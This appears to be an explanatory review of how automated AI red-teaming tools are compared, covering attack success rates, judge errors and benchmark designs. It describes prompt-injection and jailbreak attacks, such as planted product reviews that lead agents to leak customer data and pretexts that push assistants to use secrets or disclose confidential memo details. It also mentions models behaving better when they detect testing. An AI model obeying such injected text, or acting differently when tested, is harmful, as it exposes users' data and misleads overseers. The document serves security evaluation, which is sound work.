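# Comparative Studies of AI Red-Teaming Tools: How the Tools Are Tested and Why the Results Conflict

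## What red-teaming tools do and what it means to test one

An AI red-teaming tool is software that automatically attacks an AI system and reports which attacks succeeded. Papers also call these tools scanners, frameworks or services. The term "red team" comes from computer security, where a red team acts as an intruder so that a system's owner learns its weaknesses before real intruders do. People can also red-team AI systems by hand, but this is slow and takes skilled staff (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026, *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*). The system being attacked, called the target, may be a language model alone or an application built around one, with access to files, email or payments.

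Companies use these tools to look for problems before they release an AI product. When OpenAI announced in 2026 that it was buying Promptfoo, the maker of one such tool, it said that more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies used the tool. An unreliable tool can lead a company to make a bad release decision, so researchers have begun to test the tools themselves, a practice known as meta-evaluation.

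### One run from start to finish

Suppose an online shop has an assistant that answers questions about orders. The assistant can look up any order, so it can see every customer's address. The shop's rule is that the assistant may give an address only to the customer who lives there, and its security team wants to know whether a stranger could get the assistant to break this rule.

The team gives the tool a connection to the assistant, a short description of what the assistant is for, and the goal of obtaining one particular customer's address. The attack generator then produces messages. In *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) examined four tools and found two kinds of generator. Some tools draw on a fixed set of prompts prepared beforehand. Others use an attacking model, a second language model that writes the attacks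 during the run and is sometimes given the description of the target. A fixed set takes little compute and can be repeated exactly, but few of its prompts will relate to garden furniture. An attacking model can tailor its messages to the shop and try a different approach after a refusal. Tools increasingly mix the methods. The package page of garak, an open-source tool, lists more than 190 probes (its name for attack modules), some static, some dynamic and some adaptive.

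A tool can deliver an attack directly, by typing into the chat window as a shopper would, or indirectly, by leaving text where the assistant will later read it, such as in a product review or an email. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for red-teaming tools, includes an indirect case very close to the invented one. The attacker is a third-party seller on a real open-source shop platform who can post a product review but cannot open anyone's orders. A customer's shopping agent has to read the reviews and summarise recent orders, and the attack works if the agent emails the customer's details to the seller. The tool can write only one review, whereas it can send up to ten messages in the benchmark's direct attacks, so a tool that looks strong in direct attacks may be useless here. Such limits are part of the threat model, which states the attacker's goal, access, knowledge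 and resources.

The assistant now responds in words, actions or both, and its words may not match its actions. For example, it may say it has sent an email when it hasn't. In one run that Zhou and colleagues describe, a banking assistant chose the attacker as the recipient of a payment and then asked the user to confirm. The run ended there, and no money moved. Whether the attack succeeded depends on what the tester set out to detect. Zhou and colleagues required a completed payment, so they counted the run as a failure.

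The judge makes that decision in an ordinary run. A text-matching judge looks for fixed strings or patterns. A search for the customer's exact address misses an abbreviated version, while a search for anything shaped like an address also flags the shop's own returns depot. A model judge is a language model instructed to read the exchange and decide whether the assistant broke the rule. It handles unexpected wording better but can misapply its instructions. Brokman and colleagues found that in long conversations, the judge in PyRIT, Microsoft's tool, also decided after each reply whether the attack should continue. Such a judge affects the attack as well as the score. If it wrongly reports a leak in the second reply, the tool stops before making later attempts that might have been better.

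The tool's last step is to produce a report. In the version of Garak that Brokman and colleagues used, the report listed every prompt with its response and verdict. Dreadnode, a commercial platform, ranks problems by severity and maps them to published security standards, according to Otto (2026) in *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode*. Most readers will look first at the attack success rate (ASR).

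### Three questions behind one score

Srivastava and colleagues define the ASR as the proportion of attacks that draw an unacceptable response. (Some papers count attack goals instead of single attempts, which usually gives a higher figure for the same run.) If the shop's report shows an ASR of 23%, that figure depends on how weak the assistant is, how good the tool is at attacking, and how accurate the tool's judge is. The ASR would fall if the attacks became clumsier or the judge began to overlook leaks, even if the assistant stayed the same.

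The table uses invented counts to show the judge's role. The tool made 200 attempts, and someone then checked each reply against the shop's customer records.

| | Judge reports a leak | Judge reports no leak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address leaked | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Address did not leak | 16 | 144 | 160 |
| Total | 46 | 154 | 200 |

The judge's recall, or true-positive rate, is the share of real leaks it catches, 30 of 40, or 75%. Its precision is the share of its alarms that are real, 30 of 46, or about 65%. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless replies it counts as leaks, 16 of 160, or 10%. The reported ASR is 46 of 200, or 23%, while the true ASR is 40 of 200, or 20%. The two are close only because the 10 missed leaks and 16 false alarms partly cancel.

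If *s* stands for the true success rate, then

reported ASR = recall × *s* + false-positive rate × (1 − *s*),

which here gives 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.23. The second term does not vanish when *s* is zero. Against an assistant that never leaks anything, this judge would still report about 20 successes in 200 attempts. Nor does an equal score mean equal skill. A second tool might obtain only 8 real leaks in 200 attempts, with a judge that catches all 8 and wrongly flags 38 of the other 192 replies. It too would report 46 successes and an ASR of 23%.

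Even after correcting for the judge, *s* depends on both the attack and the target. A tester cannot separate their contributions from a single run, so something has to be held constant. To compare tools as attackers, Zhou and colleagues gave every tool the same targets in the same starting state. They replaced the tools' own verdicts with oracles, which are checks of records or system state made outside the tool. In their shop, the oracle searches outgoing mail for real customer data. Without this step, they argue, differences in attacking ability would be confused with differences in judgement. To test a judge, the tester instead keeps the replies the same and compares the verdicts. Brokman and colleagues labelled more than a thousand responses by hand for this purpose.

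The shop wants to evaluate its own assistant, so it would keep the tool the same and change the assistant. Even then, it learns only how the assistant handles that tool's attacks. Srivastava and colleagues give the example of a banking chatbot, which should be tested with attacks related to banking. If the attacks are unrelated, the ASR can be misleading, and comparing it with another application's ASR is even more misleading.

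Recall has a second meaning in this field that is easy to confuse with the first. A judge's recall is measured over replies, while a whole tool's recall is the share of the target's flaws that the tool finds. If the shop assistant has five distinct ways of leaking an address and the tool finds two, the tool's recall is 40%, however well its judge performs. Calculating that figure requires a complete list of the target's flaws, which nobody has for a working AI product.

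### Why a clean report is ambiguous

In the review attack on the shopping agent, none of the four tools that Zhou and colleagues tested obtained the customer's details in any of its three runs. The agent may be safe, but the result would be the same if it had a serious weakness that none of the tools came close to finding.

A report with no findings can have several causes. The target may have resisted the attacks. The attacks may have been poor, or may never have arrived because a connection failed or the review did not appear in time. The judge may have missed a success. If the tool uses a model to write attacks, that model may have refused to write them. Zhou and colleagues ran all their attackers on OpenAI's GPT models because some newer models may refuse. A tool's apparent skill therefore depends partly on the attacking model its user chooses.

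Good record-keeping can rule out some of these explanations for a negative result. Zhou and colleagues logged failed runs separately and counted only completed runs with a valid oracle result, which excludes broken deliveries and careless judging. It does not show whether the target resisted the attack or the attack was weak. They therefore take a negative result to mean only that the tool did not demonstrate the attack under the tested conditions, not that the target is secure.

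How reassuring a clean report should be depends on the tool's recall. Suppose half of all shop assistants have the address flaw and the tool raises no false alarms. If the tool finds the flaw in 80% of the assistants that have it, about 17% of the assistants with a clean report are still flawed. If it finds the flaw in only 25%, that share rises to about 43%, only slightly below the 50% expected without a test. The tools need testing because a shop needs to know the recall to interpret a clean report, but the report would look the same in both cases.

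Testing is also harder when a model can tell a test from real use, a problem that most engineering doesn't have. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this has become more common, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. The report is concerned with the most capable general models, but a shop's chatbot built on one could in principle also behave better under a tool's barrage of odd messages than with one patient user.

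### Static analysers as a precedent

Software engineers have already faced many of the difficulties that red-teaming tools now raise. They met them with static analysers, programs that look for flaws in source code without running it. An analyser might, for example, flag a line where text typed by a visitor goes unchecked into a database command. The many analysers on the market reported different flaws in the same program, and programmers disputed a good part of what they reported. Nobody could compute recall directly, because nobody had a complete list of the flaws in any large real program. Researchers have spent more than twenty years working around the lack of such a list, for example by planting faults on purpose, and their work shows which remedies succeeded. CyberSecEval, Meta's tool for testing models that write code, even uses static analysers within its judge, as Brokman and colleagues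 describe, so any mistakes the analysers make can pass into its scores.

A static analyser that reads the same file twice will normally give the same findings, so one run may be enough to test it. But a red-teaming tool's results can vary between runs, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random and an attack that fails once may succeed minutes later. Srivastava and colleagues warn that an ASR measured in one session may not be the same in the next. A red-teaming tool therefore needs repeated runs before its score means much.

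People also disagree far more about what counts as harm. Anyone would call it a leak if an assistant gave a stranger a customer's full address, but it is less clear whether confirming that the customer lives in a certain town is also a leak. More generally, garak's developers write in a summary in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* that a security weakness in one setting may be no issue in another. Programmers dispute analysers' findings too, but mostly over whether a flaw exists or matters in practice, whereas disputes about AI systems often begin with whether the behaviour was wrong.

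The target of a test can also change. A tester can store a version of a program and return to it years later, but if a company rents its model over the internet, the provider may alter or withdraw it. Zhou and colleagues specified the exact dated versions of their models and restored a clean copy of each application before every attempt, because an attack can leave traces that affect the next one.

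The two also differ in method. The analyser reads the code and reports suspected flaws, which somebody must then confirm. The red-teaming tool works only from the target's behaviour, and its finding comes with a transcript. This makes it more like a fuzzer, a program that feeds strange inputs to running software and waits for a crash. But a crash is easy to recognise, whereas a red-teaming tool has to rely on its judge to recognise a successful attack.

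### The tools and their owners in late 2026

Four open-source tools recur in recent work: garak, PyRIT, Promptfoo and DeepTeam. NVIDIA and outside volunteers maintain garak, according to NVIDIA's *garak* site. Microsoft develops PyRIT, a framework in which security teams script their own attacks. The start-up Confident AI created DeepTeam, a Python package. The version numbers in the table, except Dreadnode's, come from *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) by Agent Security Index, which read them from the projects' code repositories on 9 November.

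| Tool | Owner or maker | Latest version | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | NVIDIA | 0.17.1 (October 2026) | Open source |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | 1.1.0 (September 2026) | Open source |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | 0.125.1 (October 2026) | Open source, with paid editions |
| DeepTeam | Confident AI | 1.0.9 (November 2025) | Open source |
| A.I.G | Tencent | 4.6.9 (November 2026) | Open source |
| Dreadnode | Dreadnode; sale to CrowdStrike pending | 2.0.46 in the test by Zhou and colleagues | Commercial |
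| SPLX | Zscaler | Not published | Commercial |

Ownership of red-teaming tools has changed quickly. Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026) dates the Promptfoo deal to March. Promptfoo tests OpenAI's models, and its project page now describes it as part of OpenAI and still under the permissive MIT licence. In its statement on the deal, Promptfoo promised to keep maintaining the open-source suite. In early November the security company CrowdStrike agreed to buy Dreadnode for a reported $95 million. Otto gives the expected closing as the fourth quarter of CrowdStrike's 2027 financial year. Later that month Kelly (2026), in *Zscaler was the biggest network asset still for sale*, covered CrowdStrike's planned purchase of Zscaler, which owns SPLX. If both deals close, CrowdStrike will own two competing commercial tools.

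Versions change even faster. Brokman and colleagues examined garak 0.9 and PyRIT 0.2 in the second half of 2024, and a user today would install much later versions of both. Zhou and colleagues, publishing in November 2026, tested the current releases of PyRIT and DeepTeam but an outdated release of Promptfoo, 0.122.2.

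## Published comparisons and where they disagree

Few researchers have run several red-teaming tools against the same targets and published the results. Brokman and colleagues, at Fujitsu Research, believed their 2024 study was the first hands-on comparison of open-source tools. Zhou and colleagues, at the National University of Singapore, released their comparison, GreyZone, in November 2026. Together, the two studies cover seven tools. PyRIT, the only tool in both, had some of the lowest success rates in the 2024 study but tied for the highest in GreyZone.

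### Four chat models in 2024

Brokman and colleagues started from 16 tools and kept the four they considered most complete and best maintained: garak, PyRIT, CyberSecEval and Giskard. They used versions from late 2024, so the results do not cover later releases. The targets were Cohere's Command R, Meta's LLaMA 3 8B, Mistral Small and OpenAI's GPT-4o. These were plain chat models with no inbox or payment system to misuse, so an attack could succeed only by getting a model to write something it should not have.

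Each tool used its own prompts and its own judge to count successful attacks. Together, the tools sent each model more than 5,000 prompts, with 3,947 from garak, 1,008 from CyberSecEval, 330 from PyRIT and 190 from Giskard. To make the results comparable, the researchers sorted about 35 types of attack into five categories. Jailbreaks, which try to persuade a model to ignore its safety rules, are the only category that appears in all four tools. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) that each tool reported for jailbreaks.

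| Tool | Jailbreak prompts | Command R | LLaMA 3 8B | Mistral Small | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 802 | 73% | 39% | 59% | 55% |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | 50.9% | 45% | 47% | 48.6% |
| PyRIT | 310 | 8% | 7% | 30% | 9% |
| Giskard | 90 | 56.7% | 10% | 17.8% | 7.8% |

In garak's tests, more than half of jailbreak attempts on GPT-4o succeeded, compared with about one in thirteen in Giskard's. The tools' rankings of the models are more consistent. Three of the four tools had their highest success rate on Command R, and three had their lowest on LLaMA 3. But the difference between Command R and GPT-4o is very large in Giskard's results and almost zero in PyRIT's and CyberSecEval's.

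The results conflict partly because "jailbreak" means different things in different tools. In garak, the category included attacks that give the model a new persona, requests in disguised encodings, and a published set of questions that a careful model should decline. One of Giskard's two jailbreak tests adds control characters to a message and checks whether the reply changes significantly. Such a change may well be a fault, but it has little to do with safety rules. CyberSecEval's jailbreaks were prompt injections, which are instructions meant to override those of the application's developer. A tool whose goals are easier to reach will report a higher attack success rate (ASR) even if its attacks are no better.

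The code-generation category has the same problem. On GPT-4o, garak reported 65% and CyberSecEval 19.5%. garak prompts the model for malicious software, which tests whether it will help an attacker. Much of CyberSecEval's test instead gives the model the ten lines of code before a known insecure passage, to see whether it will write the insecure passage without being asked to.

Even a single tool's overall rate depends on the averaging method. garak's combined ASR on GPT-4o is about 24% if every prompt counts equally and 45% if every category does. The figures differ because 2,852 of garak's prompts belong to one category, context and continuation attacks, which try to draw out biased or offensive text and succeeded only 11% of the time.

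Brokman and colleagues concluded that garak had the most effective attacks and PyRIT the most reliable judge. They calculated a margin of error for each category and model from 1,045 hand-labelled responses. The largest margin was 26%, for garak's context and continuation attacks on Command R. They equate this with a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks. They left out responses with ambiguous outcomes, so the judges probably do worse in ordinary use.

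Judging errors could explain some of the gap on GPT-4o, but probably not all of it. The judges' margin of error for jailbreaks was 16.8% for garak and 8.9% for PyRIT. If these are shares of all responses, and if every error by garak's judge was a false alarm and every error by PyRIT's was a missed success, the corrected rates would be about 38% for garak and 18% for PyRIT, still a twofold difference.

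The table of margins seems to mix units. Of its 40 entries, 31 lie between 3% and 27%, and the other nine are 0.2% or less. Four of the nine belong to garak's gradient-based attacks, which use text computed from a model's internal workings. The researchers labelled 60 responses in that category, so a single error would be 1.7% of them, yet one of the printed margins is 0.05%. The nine entries look like fractions with a percent sign added by mistake, in which case 0.05% means 5%.

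Converting the nine entries reverses the order of PyRIT and Giskard. As printed, PyRIT's margin averages 8.1% over its categories and targets, just below Giskard's 8.8%. After conversion, PyRIT's average rises to 12.3% and Giskard's to 11.2%. PyRIT still leads on jailbreaks alone, with 7.2% against 8.5%. garak and CyberSecEval stay behind both, at about 15% and 16%, so it is reasonable to conclude that the two tools with model judges made fewer errors than the two that mostly matched text. Whether PyRIT's judge was the best of the four depends on how much weight each category gets.

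PyRIT's low success rates also reflect how Brokman and colleagues set it up. PyRIT and Giskard supplied some attacks only as instructions, so the researchers had to build those attacks themselves. They also left out PyRIT's features that rely on a person to supply and refine prompts. A skilled user might have achieved higher success rates with the same version of PyRIT, while garak required much less user input.

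Old results like these can still be cited long after the software has changed. *AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026) introduced a testing framework and included a table of existing tools. It cites the 2024 study for garak's "high margin of error" and PyRIT's "relatively low attack success rates" in single-turn attacks, without mentioning the versions. Some of the old findings may still hold. For example, *When Scanners Lie* (2026) found that 82% of the built-in judges in garak 0.13.2 were still rule-based. But the success rates and error margins would need to be measured again.

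### Ten applications in 2026

Zhou and colleagues attacked complete applications. They ran local copies of ten third-party open-source agents, including a coding assistant, an email manager, a stock-trading agent and a smart-home controller. They replaced some outside services with stand-ins, such as a simulated trading system and an emulated Gmail account.

Each of the 46 scenarios fixes the attacker's goal, the rule the attack would break, what the attacker can reach and the application's starting state. For each tool, the researchers wrote an adapter, which is software that connects the tool to a shared interface. The interface limits the tool to what the scenario's attacker could do. Oracles decided every result. Every tool attempted every scenario three times, for 552 runs in total. The researchers excluded another eight invalid attempts and two incomplete ones.

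| Tool | Successes in 138 runs | Success rate | Mean score out of 46 | Mean time per run | Mean tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyRIT | 35 | 25.4% | 10.50 | 119.8 s | 12,070 |
| Dreadnode | 35 | 25.4% | 10.42 | 67.8 s | 18,400 (estimate) |
| Promptfoo | 35 | 25.4% | 9.92 | 132.5 s | 18,790 |
| DeepTeam | 29 | 21.0% | 8.83 | 122.9 s | 19,400 |

Three tools tied on successes, and DeepTeam had six fewer, a gap that chance might explain. The tied tools differ in the score column because some scenarios award partial credit. In one, the coding assistant has access to four secret credentials, and every successful attack obtained exactly one. Each of those runs counts as a full success in the second column but adds only a quarter of a point to the score. If only runs with full credit counted, PyRIT would have 29 successes, Dreadnode 27 and Promptfoo 25.

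Different tools do best on different cost figures. Model providers charge by the token, a short piece of text that is often a word or part of one. PyRIT used the fewest tokens. At the published rates for GPT-4.1 mini, one PyRIT run would cost between half a cent and two cents, so companies are unlikely to choose between these tools on cost.

Dreadnode was by far the fastest tool on average, but its lead comes from a single application, ZerePy, an agent that posts on social media and makes cryptocurrency payments. Dreadnode's runs against ZerePy took 24 seconds on average, while the other tools took between 553 and 731 seconds. Without ZerePy's four scenarios, the average run took 65 seconds for DeepTeam, 69 for PyRIT, 72 for Dreadnode and 92 for Promptfoo.

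### Where every tool failed

No tool succeeded in any run on three of the ten applications: the banking assistant (two scenarios), the smart-home controller (six), and kubectl-ai, an assistant for managing clusters of servers (six). These account for 14 scenarios and 168 runs.

In 13 of those 14 scenarios, the attack was indirect, delivered through content such as an invoice, a web page or a server log. The tool therefore had one injection per run instead of the ten messages of a direct attack. PyRIT's runs against kubectl-ai lasted 3.3 seconds on average.

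The same pattern extends to the trading agent and the online shop, which also had to be attacked through planted content such as news items, reviews and invoices. Including these two applications, 24 of the 46 scenarios required planted content, and the tools succeeded in 16 of 288 runs, or about 6%. Twelve of those 16 successes came from one shop scenario, in which the attacker gets an agent to buy something outside the category its user asked for. In the other 22 scenarios, most of them conversations, the tools succeeded in 118 of 264 runs, or about 45%.

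The limit of one injection per attempt is a likely reason the tools failed to break three of the applications, but the applications differ in other ways too. Some may have better safeguards, or the tools may be worse at writing text for an invoice than for a chat. The target model cannot be the whole explanation, because all three unbroken applications ran on GPT-4.1 mini, as did several that the tools broke into repeatedly. A rerun with ten injections per attempt would show how much the limit matters. It would also be more realistic in some scenarios, since a dishonest seller can post more than one review.

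### Attacks that came close

Counting only successes gives a near miss the same score as an immediate refusal. In one run that Zhou and colleagues describe, Promptfoo posed as a member of a software project and tried to get a secret key out of the coding assistant. The assistant refused, but a few messages later it agreed to use the key in a test login and report the outcome. The login failed, and Promptfoo used the error message as a pretext for asking to see more. The assistant refused again, and none of its ten replies contained the key.

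The oracle correctly recorded a failure, since the goal was to obtain the key. But an outsider had persuaded the assistant to use a secret on their behalf, which the system's owner would probably want to know. The success rate doesn't show this, so a reader would have to look at the transcript.

The unfinished bank payment raises a similar problem. The goal description given to Promptfoo included the step where the assistant asks its user to confirm a payment, but Promptfoo did not use this information in the text it planted in the invoice. The run ended when the assistant asked for confirmation, so it does not show whether a customer in a hurry would have approved the payment.

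In another case, on the workplace platform Clawith, the attack did succeed. Promptfoo posed as an ordinary employee and obtained three confidential details from a memo about a planned takeover. The assistant first refused, then accepted the employee's unsupported claim that a manager had approved the request. Yet the main results list no successes for Promptfoo in three runs of this scenario. The case study apparently comes from a separate run. If so, Promptfoo was able to carry out an attack for which it officially scored zero, and other zeros in the results may be equally misleading.

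Zhou and colleagues warn that three repetitions are weak evidence where a tool succeeded only once. They also state that the results depend on the adapters and the attack strategy configured for each tool, and that other models, budgets or deployments could change the results. Eight applications ran on GPT-4.1 mini and two on Claude Haiku 4.5, both small models from 2025. Fewer attacks might succeed against stronger models, which would lower every tool's rate. The ranking of the tools might also change, for example if one tool relies on simple tricks that work only on small models.

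### What differs between the two studies

| | Brokman and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Four chat models | Ten applications with tools and data |
| Attack goals | Each tool's own | The same 46 for every tool |
| Judge | Each tool's own, with a check against hand labels | Oracles |
| Budget | 190 to 3,947 prompts per model, depending on the tool | Ten messages or one injection per run, three runs |
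| Who chooses where to attack | The tool | The researchers |

PyRIT's jailbreak rates of 9% on GPT-4o and 25.4% in GreyZone are therefore barely comparable, and they don't show that the tool became almost three times as good. PyRIT changed between the two studies, but so did everything else in the table. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) treats red teaming as a way of estimating a quantity that a threat model defines. On that view, two success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity, and these two do not.

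The results for Dreadnode's platform differ even more. The company's own paper, *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026), reports an ASR of about 85% against Meta's Llama Scout, while the same platform reached 25.4% in GreyZone. In the company's case study, the platform tried to obtain harmful text, such as instructions for deploying ransomware, from a bare model. It could use more than 45 kinds of attack, and it scored the replies itself. In GreyZone, it had to make an application perform an action, often with a single injection, and an outside check determined whether it had succeeded. Neither number is necessarily wrong, but users should probably expect a rate below 85% in their own applications.

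The last row of the table matters most to a buyer, because companies use these tools partly to find problems they had not thought of. Brokman and colleagues let each tool choose what to test and gave credit for variety, which is where garak did best, but this meant that the tools ran different tests. Zhou and colleagues gave all the tools the same goals, but also specified what to attack and through which opening. A tool that explores badly but attacks well would therefore do fine in GreyZone, while one that spotted the unguarded invoice field in an unfamiliar banking application but wrote a clumsy attack for it would get no credit for finding the field.

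The 2026 design is more useful to a shop that already knows which failures it wants to prevent, such as leaking a customer's address. Neither study helps much if the shop still needs to find out which failures to worry about. The 2024 study comes closer, but it counted the attacks in each tool and measured how often they worked on general-purpose chat models. It did not test whether a tool could find the weak points of a particular application.

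### Assessments of single tools and neighbouring products

Most other published comparisons list features or prices. Agent Security Index covers 16 tools but, by its own account, has no laboratory results yet. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and the OWASP AI Exchange, a project that publishes guidance on AI security, went further in *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), but they examined only PyRIT. They set it up with OpenAI's GPT-4 and compared its abilities with their earlier guide to red-teaming agents, which lists 12 categories of threat.

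The Alliance's results are mostly ratings. It gives PyRIT more than 95% for automating core red-teaming work, 80% for testing how agents respond to hostile prompts, 40% for checking what an agent actually does, and 30% for built-in reporting. It shows no calculation for these percentages, so they are best read as expert opinion. It also found that PyRIT takes a lot of work to use, because users must supply their own attack prompts and find an attacking model that will not refuse the work.

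The low rating for checking an agent's actions is the most useful finding. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, PyRIT reads an agent's written replies but does not observe which tools the agent uses or how its memory changes. It would therefore miss a forbidden payment that the agent does not mention in its reply. This is consistent with the results of Zhou and colleagues, who supplied adapters to connect PyRIT to the applications and oracles to monitor the agents' actions. With these additions, PyRIT produced 35 verified violations. PyRIT can evidently attack agents, but its users have to build a way to detect the outcome.

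An appendix to the assessment contains a test plan with examples of expected output, which could be mistaken for test results. For attacks that try to give an agent false memories, the example lists 20 prompts, with 18 refusals, one successful attack and one unclear reply. For attempts to misuse the agent's tools, it lists 19 refusals and one unclear reply. Running the tests is the plan's next step. Under the plan, a well-protected model should refuse more than 95% of the prompts and give in to fewer than 5%. With 20 prompts, one successful attack is already 5%, so a model would have to refuse all 20 to pass.

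*SkillSecurer* (2026) is a more careful comparison from a neighbouring field. It tests scanners for agent skills, which are packages of instructions that an agent loads to learn a task. These scanners look for malicious instructions hidden in the package, so they have more in common with static analysers than with tools that attack a running system. The study tests its own scanner, products from Cisco and NVIDIA, and Tencent's A.I.G on the same files with planted injections. Every scanner that needed a language model used Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers routed traffic from the three outside products through a program that recorded calls, tokens and cost, which avoids estimates like the one for Dreadnode's tokens.

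*SkillSecurer* counted a scan that failed to run as a missed detection, whereas Zhou and colleagues excluded invalid runs. This choice would also matter in a test of red-teaming tools. Excluding failed runs gives a better measure of attacking skill, but counting them better reflects what a customer will experience, since a tool that often crashes finds less.

The other choice is what counts as a correct detection. For the three outside products, the researchers checked whether the evidence in each report concerned the planted injection or an unrelated part of the file. Without this check, a scanner that flagged a poisoned file because of a harmless line elsewhere in it would get full credit. It was sometimes debatable which part the evidence concerned, so the researchers gave a lower and an upper bound for each product's rate of correct detections.

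## How the judge changes the score

Judging errors may explain part of the gap between garak's and PyRIT's jailbreak rates in 2024, but the two tools also sent different prompts. A cleaner test of the judge's effect keeps the attacks and the target's replies fixed and changes only the judge. Researchers who have done this found that scores shifted enough to make a weak attack look strong or to swap two models in a safety ranking.

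### How rules and models go wrong

Text-matching judges take little compute, and their verdicts are easy to explain. But a single word can mean opposite things in different replies. Brokman and colleagues describe a rule in Giskard that treated any reply containing "unethical" as a refusal. When one target replied that it was willing to produce unethical content, the rule recorded a failed attack. A rule in garak missed a successful attack because it looked for a persona's name followed by a colon, and the target took on the persona but left out the colon.

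Model judges can score a reply wrongly even when they interpret it correctly. In a PyRIT conversation, the target answered the same question twice, first with a refusal and then with the requested information. The judge's written explanation shows that it detected the information but treated any refusal as proof that the attack had failed. Giskard uses one model to write safety requirements and another to apply them. For one test, the first model wrote a requirement that the assistant offer users a way to report problems. The target correctly refused to help someone break into a school's computers, but the judge failed the reply because it didn't offer a way to report problems.

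Meta's security experts wrote the rules for CyberSecEval's static-analysis judge, which applies them through simple pattern matching and two existing analysers, Weggli and Semgrep. Meta also used these rules to find the insecure code from which it built the test cases, so any type of flaw the rules don't cover is missing from both the test cases and the marking. Brokman and colleagues put the margin of error for CyberSecEval's code tests at 18% to 20%, which was larger than the reported success rate for each of the four models (10% to 19.5%). The judge was also the main target of *Rethinking CyberSecEval*, a 2024 critique by Hariharan, Majid and colleagues.

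*GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on replies to jailbreaks that had failed in five recognisable ways. The table shows how often each judge wrongly counted these replies as successes. The first two judges are simple rules. The first counts a reply as a success unless it contains a refusal word such as "cannot", and the second counts it as a success if it contains an agreeable word such as "sure". The other four judges are language models with different instructions.

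| Judge | Agrees, then refuses | General advice only | Restates the request | Garbled text | Misunderstands the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-word rule | 8% | 36% | 88% | 74% | 73% |
| Agreeable-word rule | 85% | 62% | 34% | 45% | 66% |
| HarmBench | 31% | 13% | 64% | 36% | 22% |
| StrongREJECT | 22% | 25% | 17% | 11% | 39% |
| PAIR | 17% | 10% | 17% | 15% | 12% |
| GuidedEval | 6% | 9% | 5% | 4% | 7% |

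GuidedEval, the researchers' own judge, did best. It gives the judge model a checklist for each harmful question, with an average of 4.3 specific points that a useful answer would contain. The model only checks whether each point is present, which leaves less room for interpretation. Scores from different judge models varied at least 76% less with the checklists than with the other instructions. The false-positive rates are approximate because a language model picked out the failed replies, and a few of those contained some harmful information.

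The choice of judge also affected which attack looked best. The refusal-word rule ranked six attack methods in almost the reverse of GuidedEval's order. An attack that produces garbled text would score very high under this rule, since garbled text rarely contains a refusal.

Huang and colleagues also report that the best attack method scored only about 30% on their benchmark, although claimed scores for some methods had exceeded 90% elsewhere. Better judging explains only part of that drop, because the benchmark also uses its own selection of questions and GuidedEval awards partial credit, so a reply with two of four checklist points counts as half a success.

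### Replacing garak's judges

In *When Scanners Lie* (March 2026), a team at Fujitsu tested how the judge affects a whole garak scan. They ran 25 attack categories against Mistral Small, Command A and GPT-5 mini, with up to 100 prompts per category and three repeats, which produced about 23,000 prompt-reply pairs. garak's own judges marked every pair, and so did Grok 4.1, a language model given the same general instructions for every category.

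The two judges disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. The largest disagreement, 97%, was in a category of attacks meant to make a model support false claims. At that level of disagreement, if one judge gave a success rate of 10%, the other would give about 90%. The judges disagreed least in garak's continuation category, on 1.3% of replies.

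To check which judge was more accurate, the researchers had GPT-5.2 label the replies using more detailed instructions, without seeing the earlier verdicts. In the 22 unstable categories, garak's judges matched these labels 72% of the time and Grok 4.1 matched them 89% of the time. GPT-4o scored 85% and Phi-4 scored 82%. A majority vote of Grok, GPT-4o and Phi-4 scored 88%, slightly worse than Grok alone.

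The average hides large differences between categories. The table shows the three categories where Grok gained most and the four where garak's own judges did better.

| Category | What the attack tries to obtain | garak's judge | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | Support for a false claim | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| MalwareGen | Malicious software | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| Divergence | A breakdown during a repetitive task | 37.0% | 100.0% |
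| Leak Replay | Missing words from a known text | 88.0% | 79.0% |
| TAP | Compliance with a harmful request | 82.1% | 74.6% |
| AV Spam Scanning | Test strings that security filters recognise | 100.0% | 97.8% |
| ANSI Escape | Control codes for a computer terminal | 89.3% | 89.0% |

The first three categories account for about 60% of the overall gap. In the other 19 categories, garak's judges average 81% and Grok averages 88%. Most of garak's judging problem therefore comes from a few bad rules, which a user could fix without replacing everything.

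Rules work well when success means that a specific piece of text appears in the reply, as with leaked passages, test strings and control codes. In those three categories, garak's judges beat all three models. In TAP, however, GPT-4o and Phi-4 both did better than garak's judge, so the rules' apparent advantage there reflects a weakness of Grok.

Selective replacement is also cheaper. Replacing the judges with the most room for improvement raised accuracy from 72% to 82% for an extra 15 cents per scan. Spending an extra $1.66 instead raised it to 88.6%. Accuracy peaked at 89.9% with 17 judges replaced and fell to 89.3% when Grok judged all 22 categories, which cost an extra $5.25. The scan itself cost about $15, so most companies could afford even full replacement.

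The main weakness of the study is that its reference labels come from another language model, GPT-5.2. The first author checked 200 of them by hand and agreed with 93%. In the rest, GPT-5.2 had wrongly reported a success ten times and missed a real success four times. If about 7% of all the labels are wrong, the true accuracy could be from 65% to 79% for garak's judges and from 82% to 96% for Grok. Grok would still be more accurate, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

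The results for single categories are less reliable, because 200 checks across 25 categories is only eight per category. Three of the ten false alarms were in ANSI Escape, where GPT-5.2 sometimes wrongly counted a partial result as complete. A strict rule would be marked wrong for correctly rejecting such a reply, so garak's judge may be better in this category than the table suggests.

### Changes to the judge's instructions

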